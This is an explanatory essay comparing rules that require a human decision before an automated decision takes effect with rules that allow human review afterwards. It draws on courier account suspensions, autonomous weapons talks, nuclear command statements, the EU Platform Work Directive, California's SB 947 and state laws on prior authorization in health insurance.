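# Human Decision Before the Act or Human Review on Appeal: Two Ways of Reserving Decisions to People

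## Where the human stands in an automated decision

An automated decision is a decision that a computer system makes from data about a person, using either fixed rules or a model trained on past cases. Welfare offices, banks, employers and online platforms use such systems to refuse benefits, grant loans, sort job applications and close accounts. Because the systems make mistakes, laws and policies often reserve part of the decision to people. Some require a person to make the decision before it takes effect. Others let the system's decision take effect at once and give the person it affects a right to have a human review it.

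The European Commission described both approaches in its White Paper on artificial intelligence of February 2020. Under the stricter one, only a person could reject a claim for social security benefits. Under the looser one, a machine could reject a credit card application, provided that human review was possible afterwards. The Commission also listed two other approaches, using driverless cars as the example. A person could monitor the car in operation and stop it, or engineers could build in limits beforehand, such as a rule that the car halts in poor visibility.

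### One decision, stage by stage

Marek, an invented courier, delivers meals for a platform. The platform holds his phone's GPS positions, the times he taps "picked up" and "delivered", and any customer complaints. He regularly delivers to a cluster of tower blocks, where reflected signals shift his GPS position by about 150 metres. Three times in one week he taps "delivered" at what looks like the wrong place, and one of the three customers reports that the food never came.

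The trace records where the phone seemed to be but leaves out nearly everything that would explain it. For *When Data Becomes Judgment* (2026), Meng, Shi and colleagues interviewed 23 customers and 17 couriers on Chinese delivery platforms. They found that customers read a motionless dot on the map as laziness, while the map didn't show the slow restaurant or locked entrance behind the delay. Couriers knew this, and some chose routes that would look right on the map over quicker ones. These were customers' judgments and no fraud model was involved, but a model given only the trace lacks the same information.

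The machine then outputs a fraud score, here 0.93. The score has no effect until something turns it into a decision. On Marek's platform, that is a rule to suspend any account that scores above 0.90. The platform executes the decision within seconds, logging him out of the app and withholding €212 he has already earned.

The worker then gets a notice, which may be a single line on his phone. *The Algorithmic-Human Manager* (2026), on gig work in India, describes "policy violation" banners that come without evidence, with the appeal several taps away and its deadline unclear. It proposes replacing them with a card that shows the clause the worker is supposed to have broken, time-stamped evidence and an appeal button on one screen.

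Whether Marek can challenge the decision depends a good deal on that notice. In *Conceptualising Contestability*, Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) list the failures that have kept people from contesting decisions by American state governments: no notice that a decision had been made, a poor explanation of it, and too little information about how to appeal. They also distinguish contesting a decision from what computer scientists call recourse, which is advice on what to change to get a different result next time. Telling Marek to stand closer to the door would be recourse, but it assumes that the machine was right, and he says he was at the door.

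Even a good explanation may not help Marek much. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) argues that scholars have confused why a system reached a decision with whether the decision was correct. "Location mismatch" gives the system's reason, but to show that the mismatch is false, Marek needs the coordinates and their margin of error, which the platform has. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) adds that information can be enough to start a review without being enough to overturn the decision. Marek's word that he was there might be enough to start a review, while a photograph of the bag on the doormat might be enough to overturn the decision.

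At the review stage someone examines the case again, and this can work. In *A Mixed-Methods Analysis of the Algorithm-Mediated Labor of Online Food Deliverers* (2022), a courier in China recalls getting a negative review because a building did not let couriers go upstairs. He appealed, and the platform removed the review. The platform's system and staff handled such appeals together, so people did not decide them alone. The remedy must also be decided, and for Marek it could be some or all of an open account, the €212, pay for the days he lost, a clean record and a corrected map.

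### Before the effect or after it

People are involved throughout this chain. Engineers picked the 0.90 threshold, and somebody labelled the old cases from which the model learned. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, concludes that a right to a human decision cannot simply mean a right to some human element, since every system already has one. Claims to such a right make more sense as claims about timing, namely that a person must act after the machine has classified this particular individual. Huq notes that the right can take the form of a complete opt-out or an appeal.

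The two kinds of rule also differ in timing. Under a *prior human decision* rule, a decision has no effect until a person has made it. Marek's score would go to an analyst on the fraud desk, and his app would keep working until she had decided. Under a *review on request* rule, the machine's decision takes effect, and a person re-examines it if someone affected asks. Marek's app would lock at once, and nobody would look at his file unless he objected. Lazcoz and de Hert (2022), in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA Governance of Automated and Algorithmic Systems*, find both in Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). They treat the human as an essential component of the decision in the first case and as a safeguard available on request in the second.

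A law can require both a decision by an analyst before the act and an appeal afterwards. It can also give the appeal *suspensive effect*, so that the contested decision does not apply until the review is finished. Marek would then keep delivering during the review.

### Gates and switches

Engineers and regulators usually describe the human's place in an automated decision in terms of a loop. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) records a usage in which a human *in the loop* approves each decision, a human *on the loop* monitors and steps in on exceptions, and a human *over the loop* sets objectives and looks at aggregate performance. Lazcoz and de Hert place the person who reviews on request *out of the loop*, though they acknowledge that the phrase also describes a process with no human in it.

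Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, try to replace the image of a loop with a test of cause and effect. Involvement is *constitutive* if the process cannot produce an effective decision without the person's contribution. They call this a gate and reserve "in the loop" for it. Involvement is *corrective* if the process produces decisions by default and the person can prevent, modify or override them. They call this a switch and use "on the loop" for it. The two are adjacent levels on an older scale of automation, which Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000. At level 5 the computer acts if a human approves, and at level 6 it acts unless a human vetoes the action within a limited time. Baum and Laux argue that the step from 5 to 6 is a change of kind, although the scale treats it as one more increment.

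The two arrangements differ in what happens when the analyst does nothing. Suppose she sees the same screen under both, with Marek's map, his score and one button. If the button reads "confirm suspension" and she is at lunch, he keeps working. If it reads "stop suspension" and the lock takes effect after ten minutes, he is out of work before she gets back.

A prior human decision is therefore a gate. The act cannot go ahead without it, however routine the approval becomes, but this does not guarantee a good decision. A person who clicks "approve" on everything is in the loop by this definition, yet Baum and Laux say that such a person oversees nothing. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, takes a similar view. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) treats a decision as automated in effect when the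 operator accepts the output mainly because a machine produced it.

Review on request is harder to classify. Baum and Laux divide corrective involvement by time. It is synchronous when a person can step in before the individual decision takes effect, asynchronous when someone later reviews the logs and adjusts how the system will treat future cases, and anticipatory when people set the system's limits in advance. Marek's appeal comes too late to be synchronous, because the lock is already on. It is not asynchronous in their sense either, because he wants to change his own case rather than the treatment of future ones. If the appeal had suspensive effect, it would be synchronous even if it took a fortnight, because their test is whether the person can intervene before the decision takes effect. The classification also depends on where one draws the boundaries of the process. The reviewer is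 corrective over the whole path from GPS trace to final outcome, but she is a gate within the appeal itself if only a person may rule on it.

### Two kinds of error

Marek's suspension is a *wrongful refusal*, an error against the person affected. He is entitled to work and the platform has shut him out. The opposite error is a *wrongful grant*, as when another courier eats one order a week but taps "delivered" at the right door and scores 0.40. His account stays open, and he will not complain.

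As Lazcoz and de Hert report, Binns (2022) points out in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* that when review depends on a challenge, decision-makers are likely to re-examine only refusals, because people who have wrongly received something have no incentive to object. The customers who lost their dinners might object, but nobody tells them that the thief has passed a fraud check.

A prior human decision catches wrongful grants only if a person must also decide the favourable cases. If the platform sends the analyst only the scores above 0.90, she never opens the thief's file. The Commission's example is similar, since it reserves the *rejection* of a benefit claim to a person and does not mention approvals.

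### Four parts of correctability

According to the overview *Organizational Justice*, the psychologist Gerald Leventhal included correctability in 1980 among the rules people use to judge whether a procedure is fair, along with others such as consistency and accuracy. For automated decisions, it helps to divide correctability into four abilities: noticing a wrong decision, reversing it, repairing its effects, and changing the rule or system that produced it.

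Reopening a driver's account does not pay for the weeks when it was closed, so labour organisers need an estimate of the lost wages. *FareShare* (2025) presents a tool that makes this estimate for Uber and Lyft drivers after the platforms have cut them off, sometimes on an automated flag. Handling a complaint is also separate from finding its cause. The EDPS (2026) checklist on human intervention has separate entries for appeal mechanisms and for root-cause analysis after failures, according to the law firm DLA Piper.

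Suppose that Marek's platform uses a prior human decision and that the analyst is good at her job. She sees the tower blocks on the map, guesses what has happened and clears him. She has caught the error before it did any harm, and Marek may never hear about it. The model hasn't changed, though, and next week it will flag somebody else at the same towers. Suppose instead that she is tired and confirms the suspension. If the rule requires only a prior human decision, the mistake stands unless some other rule gives Marek an appeal.

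Under review on request, the courier is locked out immediately. He appeals, and after nine working days a reviewer reopens the account and releases the €212. By then he has lost about €720 in earnings, at €80 a day, which he recovers only if the rules on remedy provide for it. He alone was responsible for noticing the error. Two other couriers whom the model flagged at the same address went to work for a competitor and never appealed, so their suspensions remain on file as correct.

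If an engineer then finds the pattern and widens the permitted distance around tower blocks from 50 metres to 200, every later courier at that address benefits, including those who would not have appealed. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) makes the same point about court-ordered improvements to an algorithm, which carry over to every case the system handles. But Marek is still missing his €720. The wider margin may also let through a few couriers who really are stealing, replacing some wrongful refusals with wrongful grants.

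### The question in dispute

Almost any of these arrangements would work for one courier and one careful analyst, but platforms operate at a much larger scale. Meng and colleagues report that Chinese services such as Meituan handled more than 150 million orders a day in July 2025. At that volume, a check that wrongly flagged one order in 100,000 would produce more than 1,500 cases like Marek's every day. The dispute is over which form keeps more decisions correctable, in all four senses, when machines make so many of them.

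There are three main positions. The first is that a decision with serious consequences should have no effect until a person has made it. Binns's thesis that only human judgment can do justice to the individual case supports this view. The second is that the machine may decide, provided that anyone affected can obtain a genuine human review. The third is that neither form corrects much unless somebody also tests and oversees the system itself. Huq's proposed "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" is one version of this third position.

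## A human must decide first: rules on lethal force and nuclear weapons

Marek's platform can reopen his account, and a court can order it to pay what it owes him. If a drone kills a man by mistake, an inquiry may find the error and lead to compensation for his family and corrected software, but it cannot undo his death. This is why the demand that a person decide beforehand has its widest support in rules on lethal force and nuclear weapons. Governments that agree on little else endorse human control over both, but the texts they have accepted mostly require less than a human decision on each attack.

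### The case for a human decision to kill

An autonomous weapon, once switched on, selects and attacks targets without a person choosing each one. Review on request cannot help someone the weapon has killed. An appeal that suspended the attack until a person ruled on it would have to come before the weapon fired, which would make it a prior human decision. Families can complain afterwards and armies do investigate strikes, which may prevent later deaths.

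Many who want a treaty would object even to a weapon that never made a mistake. They argue that killing requires a moral agent, meaning someone who understands what a death is, can hold back, and can answer for going ahead. Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps develop the law of war, has asked states to ban autonomous weapons that target people. In 2007, the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that if an autonomous weapon does something that would be a war crime, it seems unfair to blame a programmer who could not foresee it or a commander who did not choose it, and pointless to punish the machine. Sparrow held that a just war requires somebody who can answer for each killing, and concluded that armies should not use such weapons. Campaigners have made this argument at the UN talks. Stop Killer Robots told governments in its *Statement on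 Box V* (2026) that accountability is possible only with meaningful human control, which includes understanding how the system functions.

The argument from moral agency may not show that a human must decide on every target. An artillery officer who shells a wood does not see the people in it, and the law still holds him responsible. A commander who sends an autonomous weapon into a village, knowing that he cannot predict what it will hit, has himself made a reckless choice. In both attacks a person can be held responsible without having considered each victim. The ICRC is troubled by how little that person knows when making the choice. *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024), by the British campaign group Article 36, quotes the description on which much of the case rests: after activation, the user does not choose or even know the specific target, or exactly when and where force will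 be applied.

That ignorance is a legal problem under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977), which places duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do what is feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage, and cancel the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. These judgements depend on facts that change by the hour, such as whether a school bus has parked beside the radar.

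The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* likewise states that the rules on attacks impose obligations on people, not on weapons. The ICRC infers from this premise that a person must be in a position to judge the particular attack. The manual draws the opposite conclusion, that the weapon need not make any legal judgement as long as the person using it makes sure that its use is lawful. On the manual's view, a commander can do that before launch.

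### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The Pentagon's own rule follows the second line of reasoning. Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This judgement can be about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, so the directive doesn't require a human to approve every strike, although people often assume it does. In 2018 the US government told the UN's expert group that such judgement is different from manual control, and that no single level of it suits every context. What is "appropriate" therefore varies with the weapon and the mission.

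The directive does not require a person to approve every strike. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, and the Pentagon set conditions for building and fielding such weapons.

Suppose a commander sends a drone to destroy air-defence radars inside a ten-kilometre square for one hour. She knows the enemy has radars there, she has checked for civilian transmitters, and she has seen test results for the drone's sensor. She may well have exercised enough judgement before take-off to satisfy the directive. A strike-by-strike rule would also require the drone to report each radar it found and wait for a person to decide whether to attack.

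The directive does require human decisions at other points. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Some systems are exempt, including supervised weapons that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review when the military need is urgent. The directive binds American forces, but it is an internal order that the Pentagon can rewrite without a vote in Congress.

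The directive did not change in 2025, but a rewrite began in 2026. In June, President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* ordered the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense) to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The memorandum calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". That phrase concerns whose orders a system carries out, so a drone that stays inside its commander's square complies even if nobody approves its targets. Nguyen and Horowitz observe in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the memorandum places accountability for AI with the chain of command and not with outside regulators. The Pentagon had not released the new version by late September, around the end of the 90 days, according to *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI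 safeguards* (2026), the Indian news agency IANS's account of *Washington Post* reporting.

### What the UN talks kept and cut

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular arms such as blinding lasers. From 2024 to 2026, an expert group tried to agree on the elements of a possible new instrument. It worked by consensus, so a single government could block any sentence.

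The early drafts contained a ban. The November 2024 version prohibited states from using these weapons without "context-appropriate human control and judgement", according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. By January 2026, the draft instead required states to provide such control. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) objected that the draft no longer made clear that weapons without such control were forbidden.

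According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, the chair had also moved the phrase from the part of the draft on existing law to the part on obligations specific to these weapons. The move matters because if existing law already requires human control, every army must provide it today, whereas a new requirement would bind states only after they had accepted it in a binding form.

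Before the final session in late August, the ICRC (2026) urged governments to keep the draft's definition and prohibitions. Human Rights Watch (2026) defended a paragraph that allowed only humans to change a weapon's targets and mission parameters and also covered the ability to deactivate the weapon. According to IANS, American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the document on the last day. They removed several provisions, including one that required humans to review AI-identified military targets before an attack.

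No other reported provision came as close to requiring a human decision on each target before an attack. Under it, an attack on a machine-identified target would have been unlawful until a person had looked at the target. A hurried officer could still have approved every target, and officers in recent wars have reportedly approved some in seconds. The provision would also have applied to many attacks. IANS cites an earlier *Post* report that the US military used an Anthropic chatbot to help identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran.

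The same revisions weakened whatever human review remained. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final version no longer refers to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. An officer who cannot find out why a system marked a building as a command post has little basis for reaching a different conclusion.

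The text the group adopted on 4 September still affirms that compliance with the law requires control and human judgement. It also describes the weapons it covers as systems capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target with loss of life "without intervention by a human being operating the system". In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the international lawyer Aurel Sari points out that this description will be hard to apply to a network. One sensor may capture the data that suggests a target, another node may validate it and a third may carry out the attack, and these roles can change from one engagement to the next. This makes it harder to require that a person decide first, because the rule must also specify which of those steps has to wait for the person.

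The review conference of November 2026 was supposed to turn the elements into something firmer. Seven countries, among them Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed negotiations on a binding protocol. By midweek, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Løvold (2026), who works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, followed the wording through the final night in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. At about two in the morning, the draft was a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both phrases, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions was gone.

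States therefore have until 2028 to work out a possible accord, but they have not committed to making it binding, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The UN General Assembly had pushed for more in *A/RES/80/57* of December 2025, when it called on the treaty's members to complete the elements with a view to future negotiation. The United States and Russia voted against the resolution, which was only a recommendation.

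### The nuclear statements

Governments have been more explicit about nuclear weapons, but their commitments are hardly more binding. Presidents Biden and Xi, meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use them. The statement carries political weight because it came from two nuclear powers that agree on little else in arms control. However, it is not a treaty, and the two governments did not define control or provide a way to verify it.

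In December 2024 the US Congress added a statement of policy to the annual defence authorization act that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires "positive human actions". The presidents had spoken about the decision to use the weapons, while Congress addressed the steps that follow it, so that no machine turns an order into a launch on its own. The provision is part of a statute, but it declares only what "should" happen and creates no offence or enforcement procedure.

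A year later the General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications, which called for human control and oversight of those systems. More than a hundred states voted for it, while the United States and Russia voted against. Governments also oppose resolutions because of their wording or the forum, so these votes do not necessarily mean that either country wants machines to launch missiles. But the United States, by then under President Trump, declined to support a multilateral version of a principle it had affirmed with China. The resolution would not have bound the nuclear powers even if all of them had voted for it.

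The resolution went further than the Lima affirmation by covering the systems that inform a decision as well as the decision itself. Such a system produced a nuclear false alarm on 26 September 1983, when a Soviet satellite network reported that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and reported a malfunction. Sunlight reflected from clouds had fooled the sensors. Petrov had no authority to launch anything, and his superiors might have doubted the warning too. But a rule that reserved only the final decision to people would have allowed a machine to do his job, and the leader would then have had to decide based on a false report.

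### When there is no time to ask

Missile defence is a good example for governments that resist a fixed rule. If a ship's radar first detects an incoming missile at 27 kilometres and the missile travels at 900 metres per second, it arrives in 30 seconds, and the defending weapon needs part of that time to aim and fire. If eight missiles come at once and an officer needs five seconds to approve each shot, the approvals alone take 40 seconds. Since about 1980, navies have had guns, such as the American Phalanx, that can detect and shoot at incoming missiles automatically, and few people want them banned. The ICRC would allow autonomous weapons against objects that are military by nature, provided there are limits on where and for how long they operate and a human supervisor can switch them off.

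So a rule that a human must approve every shot is too strict for some defensive weapons. The argument from speed does not apply to all other airborne weapons, because an army that chooses when to attack a house usually has more than 30 seconds. Defenders of autonomy reply that jamming can cut the link to an attack drone, which must then operate without human approval or fail. Losing the drone's use in this way is a serious military disadvantage, but the argument rests on the value of the mission, which would have to be weighed against the risk to people near the target.

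A shortage of time does not by itself settle whether to automate a decision to use force. A president may have only minutes to respond to a missile launched from a submarine, yet the nuclear powers do not publicly propose to automate the response, because the consequences of a false alarm are too severe. A false alarm with a ship's gun usually wastes only some ammunition, but errors by defensive weapons can be fatal. In 2003 an American Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado jet for a missile and killed its crew of two.

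Russia's objection goes well beyond missile defence. At the preparatory meeting for the review conference, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, its delegate called human control important for compliance with the law but wanted each state to decide what form it takes. He saw no convincing case for new restrictions and argued that autonomous weapons can reduce the harm of war. They may, if they prove more accurate than frightened soldiers. But if each state defines control for itself, outsiders have no standard for judging whether its army lacks it. Austria's delegate warned at the same meeting that many national interpretations could undermine the law.

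Turkey gave a more precise answer on the expert group's last day. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate said that the wording on control and human judgement creates no new legal standard and does not require "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use. On this reading, a weapon may act by itself within mission parameters that a human authorized earlier, so the human decision still comes first, at activation.

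### Deciding at activation

Whether that counts as a decision before the act depends on what the person has decided. On the same day, the group's chair distinguished two cases while explaining which weapons the definition covers. Personnel who plan an attack may themselves determine a specific group of targets, such as a particular enemy formation they have identified. Or they may specify a category, and the system then determines which objects within it to attack. According to the chair, a weapon that selects targets within a category still meets the definition of an autonomous weapon.

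Marek's case shows why the line is in the right place. The engineers who picked the 0.90 threshold were people who set a limit before the machine acted, but they did not decide Marek's case, because they had never heard of him or the tower blocks. By Huq's test of timing, they acted too early. Likewise, a commander who authorizes attacks on "military vehicles" across a district for six hours has made a rule, which the machine then applies to a truck she has never seen.

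Activating a weapon can be almost equivalent to deciding on each target. An officer who switches on a ship's gun for ten minutes, when the sky is empty and she has been warned of missiles, knows nearly everything she would learn by looking at each target on her screen. Almost no fast object diving at the ship would be something she wanted to spare. Activation is much less like a decision on each target over a town, where vehicles of the same shape carry soldiers and refugees, and where the facts she checked at noon may be wrong by two o'clock. The time limit, the area and the type of target therefore matter more than the fact that a human pressed a button first.

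Soviet designers faced an extreme version of this problem in the 1980s with Perimeter, a system meant to guarantee retaliation if a nuclear strike killed the leadership. By most accounts, leaders could activate it in a crisis, and sensors would then look for nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the high command. These are the kind of set limits Turkey's delegate had in mind, but the designers still left the last step to a few officers in a bunker.

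Most conventional weapons with an activation rule have no such officers. They may have a supervisor who can call off the attack, which Article 57 requires if the target turns out not to be military. In Baum and Laux's terms, the commander holds a gate for the whole mission, while the supervisor holds only a switch for each strike, so if the drone finds the wrong truck while the supervisor is watching another screen, the strike goes ahead.

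## A human must decide first: rules on dismissal, account closure and refusal of care

Armies that want weapons to choose their own targets mainly argue that speed requires it. A delivery platform can seldom say the same of automatic account closures, because a courier's case can usually wait for a person to review it. Most dismissals and many refusals of medical treatment can wait too. Legislators have gone further here than the weapons talks did, by passing binding rules that require a person to decide each case. The European Union has such a rule for platform workers, California for employees, and several American states for patients. The rules differ in how much the person must do and in whether anyone can appeal afterwards.

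### The Platform Work Directive

About 43 million people in the EU work through apps (Simet and Bacciarelli, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, 2026). The Platform Work Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024) sets minimum rules for how platforms treat them. Under Article 10(5), a human must take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, and any other decision that does equivalent harm. The rule protects self-employed couriers as well as employees and has no exception for urgent cases.

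Marek's platform would break this rule every time a score above 0.90 locked somebody out. To comply, it would have to send his file to an analyst and let him keep using the app until she had decided. It is less clear whether the rule covers the €212 in withheld earnings, because Article 10(5) does not mention pay and Article 11 lists a refusal to pay separately from a suspension. A court would have to decide whether holding back nearly three days' earnings is as harmful as closing the account.

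Article 10(5) also does not specify how much thought an analyst must give a decision for it to count as the analyst's own. Article 10(2) requires competence, training and the authority to override the system, and it protects staff from dismissal, but it covers the people who oversee and evaluate the platform's systems in general. The EDPS's view of uncritical approval suggests that a court might well read similar conditions into Article 10(5). Until a court does, a platform can argue that an analyst who spent ten seconds on a file made the decision.

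If the analyst confirms the suspension, Article 11 requires the platform to give Marek written reasons by the day the suspension takes effect, and access to a contact person competent to discuss them. He or his representative can then ask for a review, and the platform must send a precise and substantiated written reply within two weeks. The article is headed "Human review", but it does not require the reviewer to be someone other than the analyst who made the decision.

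A request for review does not reopen the account. If the platform takes the full two weeks to answer, Marek loses ten working days, or €800. Those two weeks run from his request, but the platform must correct a decision that infringes his rights within two weeks of making it. A courier who objects on the fifth day may therefore get his answer on the nineteenth, five days after the deadline for correction.

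Article 11 provides unusually complete remedies. The platform must reverse the decision, or pay compensation if it cannot, and must take steps to avoid such decisions in future, if necessary by changing or abandoning the system. Of the four parts of correctability, the worker is left only with noticing the mistake. But these duties apply when the decision "infringes the rights" of the worker, and a platform may argue that an honest mistake about three deliveries did not infringe any rights. Article 11 also does not cover some self-employed people, because they count as business users under a 2019 regulation on online platforms. They keep the right to a human decision but have to complain under that regulation instead.

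Data protection authorities enforce both articles and can impose fines up to the GDPR maximum of €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

All this depends on national governments, which had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into their own law. All but four missed the deadline, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026). Simet and Bacciarelli had named Italy, Slovakia and Estonia the day before. The fourth appears to be Lithuania, since *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026), on the Hungarian news site 444, gives the same count and is tagged with those three countries and Lithuania.

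In the other 23 countries, a courier cannot yet rely on Article 10(5) against a platform, because under EU case law a directive creates no obligations between private parties until a state has transposed it. The GDPR still protects him. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) reports that the Bundesrat, which represents Germany's federal states, was still asking the government for a draft bill this autumn. Bronowicka and Kocher favour a ban on subcontracted labour in food delivery. The directive entitles a courier who works for a subcontractor to the same protection as one who deals directly with the platform, but it may be hard to establish which company's employee made the decision.

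### California's two attempts

California's legislature passed a comparable rule for workplaces in September 2025. Senate Bill 7, nicknamed the No Robo Bosses Act, would have barred employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker or deactivate an account. An employer that relied primarily on such a system would have needed a human reviewer to examine its output and gather any other relevant information. An earlier version also let workers appeal, but the Assembly removed that right, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 7* (2025).

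Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 13 October 2025. He wrote that he shared the author's concern about dismissals, and he did not reject the idea that a person should decide on them. He objected mainly to the paperwork, since the bill would have required notices from any business using "even the most innocuous tools". He also objected to a clause that would have stopped employers from using customer ratings as the main input to a system, because ratings can help them reward good work. On dismissals, he wanted to see first how well forthcoming state privacy regulations worked.

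Business groups had pressed for the veto, and CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, praised it for stopping a "sweeping" approach. State senator Choi (2025) had objected in *Veto Request* that the bill regulated decisions in which a human already took part. According to HR Dive, Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, answered that hundreds of software products for managing workers were on sale and that some had led to accidental dismissals.

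McNerney came back in 2026 with SB 947, which dropped the advance notices and the restriction on customer ratings. In June the draft still required a human reviewer to conduct an "independent investigation" before an employer could act mainly on a system's output, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026) records. The draft also covered independent contractors.

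Newsom signed a weaker version on 30 September 2026. From 1 July 2027, under the final text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that relies primarily on one must direct a human reviewer to corroborate the decision. The employer may not use the system's output if it cannot corroborate that output, or if the reviewer finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

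An independent investigation is no longer required, and the reviewer may corroborate the output with the same data that produced it. For example, software might flag a warehouse worker because her scanner was idle for forty minutes. The reviewer opens the scanner log, finds the gap and confirms the warning. The log does not show that a supervisor had sent her to help on another floor, which an independent investigation would probably have revealed. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) advises employers that a manager will need to look at evaluations, personnel files, work product and witness interviews. That is prudent advice, but the statute lists these only as things the reviewer may use.

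The successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that a late amendment replaced "worker" with "employee" throughout and deleted "deactivation" from the decisions covered. Most app-based drivers in California are independent contractors under a 2020 ballot measure. The law would therefore not help someone in Marek's position in California, although both bills were meant to address account closures, among other cases.

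Employees who do come under it have no right to a review. They get written notice that the employer relied primarily on a system and that a human corroborated the result. They also get a contact and, on request, a description of their own data. Legislators also removed a clause that would have let workers sue. The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors handle enforcement, and the civil penalty is $500 per violation.

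In an enforcement case, once someone shows that the employer used an automated system in the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. This helps a dismissed employee considerably, because she has no way of knowing how much weight her manager gave to a score. But the statute does not define "primarily", and an employer who decides that a score was just one factor among several will not send the notice that might have prompted her to complain.

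### Refusals of medical care

American health insurers often require doctors to get approval before providing a treatment, a procedure called prior authorization, so that the insurer can judge whether the treatment is medically necessary. California already barred any individual except a physician or another competent licensed professional from refusing a request on that ground, but software is arguably not an individual. SB 1120, a law sponsored by the California Medical Association that took effect in January 2025, addressed this gap by providing that software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care for reasons of medical necessity. Only a licensed clinician competent in the clinical issues may do so, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances.

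SB 1120 is more specific than either employment law about what the human must consider. Article 10(5) names no required material, and SB 947 lets the reviewer rely only on the system's own data. SB 1120 requires a Californian insurer's doctor to consider the treating doctor's recommendation, which is the evidence most likely to contradict the software. It also prohibits the software from basing its conclusions solely on data about groups of patients.

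Maryland's 2025 law follows California's in forbidding software to deny, delay or modify care. Texas went further the same year and barred insurers' reviewers from using an automated system to make a refusal "wholly or partly". Nebraska only bars refusals based solely on an algorithm, so a doctor there may still give it great weight. Arizona's law, in force since July 2026, applies whether or not the insurer uses software. The insurer's medical director must review each refusal personally, exercise independent medical judgement and not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source. None of the five laws sets a minimum time for the review, and doctors at one large insurer reportedly signed refusals in seconds.

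California extended the principle from insurers' decisions to treatment in September 2026. AB 1979, which the state's nurses' union sponsored, requires that licensed professionals keep making the decisions in clinical practice, according to the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026).

Requiring a human decision first protects patients differently from couriers. A request for prior authorization starts from no treatment, so the patient goes without the scan while waiting for the insurer's doctor. Reserving refusals to a person therefore does little good without a deadline. When SB 1120 passed, California gave insurers five business days for ordinary requests and 72 hours for urgent ones. Michigan treats a request as granted if the insurer misses its deadline, so a patient there, like Marek, benefits when nobody acts.

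State laws also miss many patients, because most Americans with health cover through a job are in plans that the employer funds itself, and federal law largely keeps states from regulating those plans. Federal rules require these plans to consult a health professional on questions of medical judgement when a patient appeals, but not at the first refusal. By contrast, federal rules require privately run Medicare plans, which cover mainly older people, to have a physician or other suitable professional review a refusal based on medical necessity before issuing it.

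### Who should carry the burden

Unions and doctors argue first that the harm begins at once. A courier loses money as soon as the app locks, and a patient may get worse while an appeal is pending. In an American Medical Association survey of 1,000 physicians in December 2024, 29 per cent said that prior authorization had led to a serious adverse event for a patient in their care. The figure is weak evidence of how often this happens, because the association campaigns against the practice and the doctors were answering from memory. It also includes cases where human reviewers caused the delay, which a rule requiring human review would not prevent.

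A person could easily spot some of the errors. The Assembly committee's analysis of SB 947 describes a company whose AI cameras marked down delivery drivers when other cars cut them off, which lost drivers their bonuses. Anyone who watched the footage could have seen the other car. It is harder to establish how often no one checks. Supporters of the bill cited a 2025 survey by ResumeBuilder, a website for job seekers, in which 60 per cent of managers used AI for critical decisions about workers and a fifth of those let it make final decisions without human input. That would be about one manager in eight, based on managers' own accounts.

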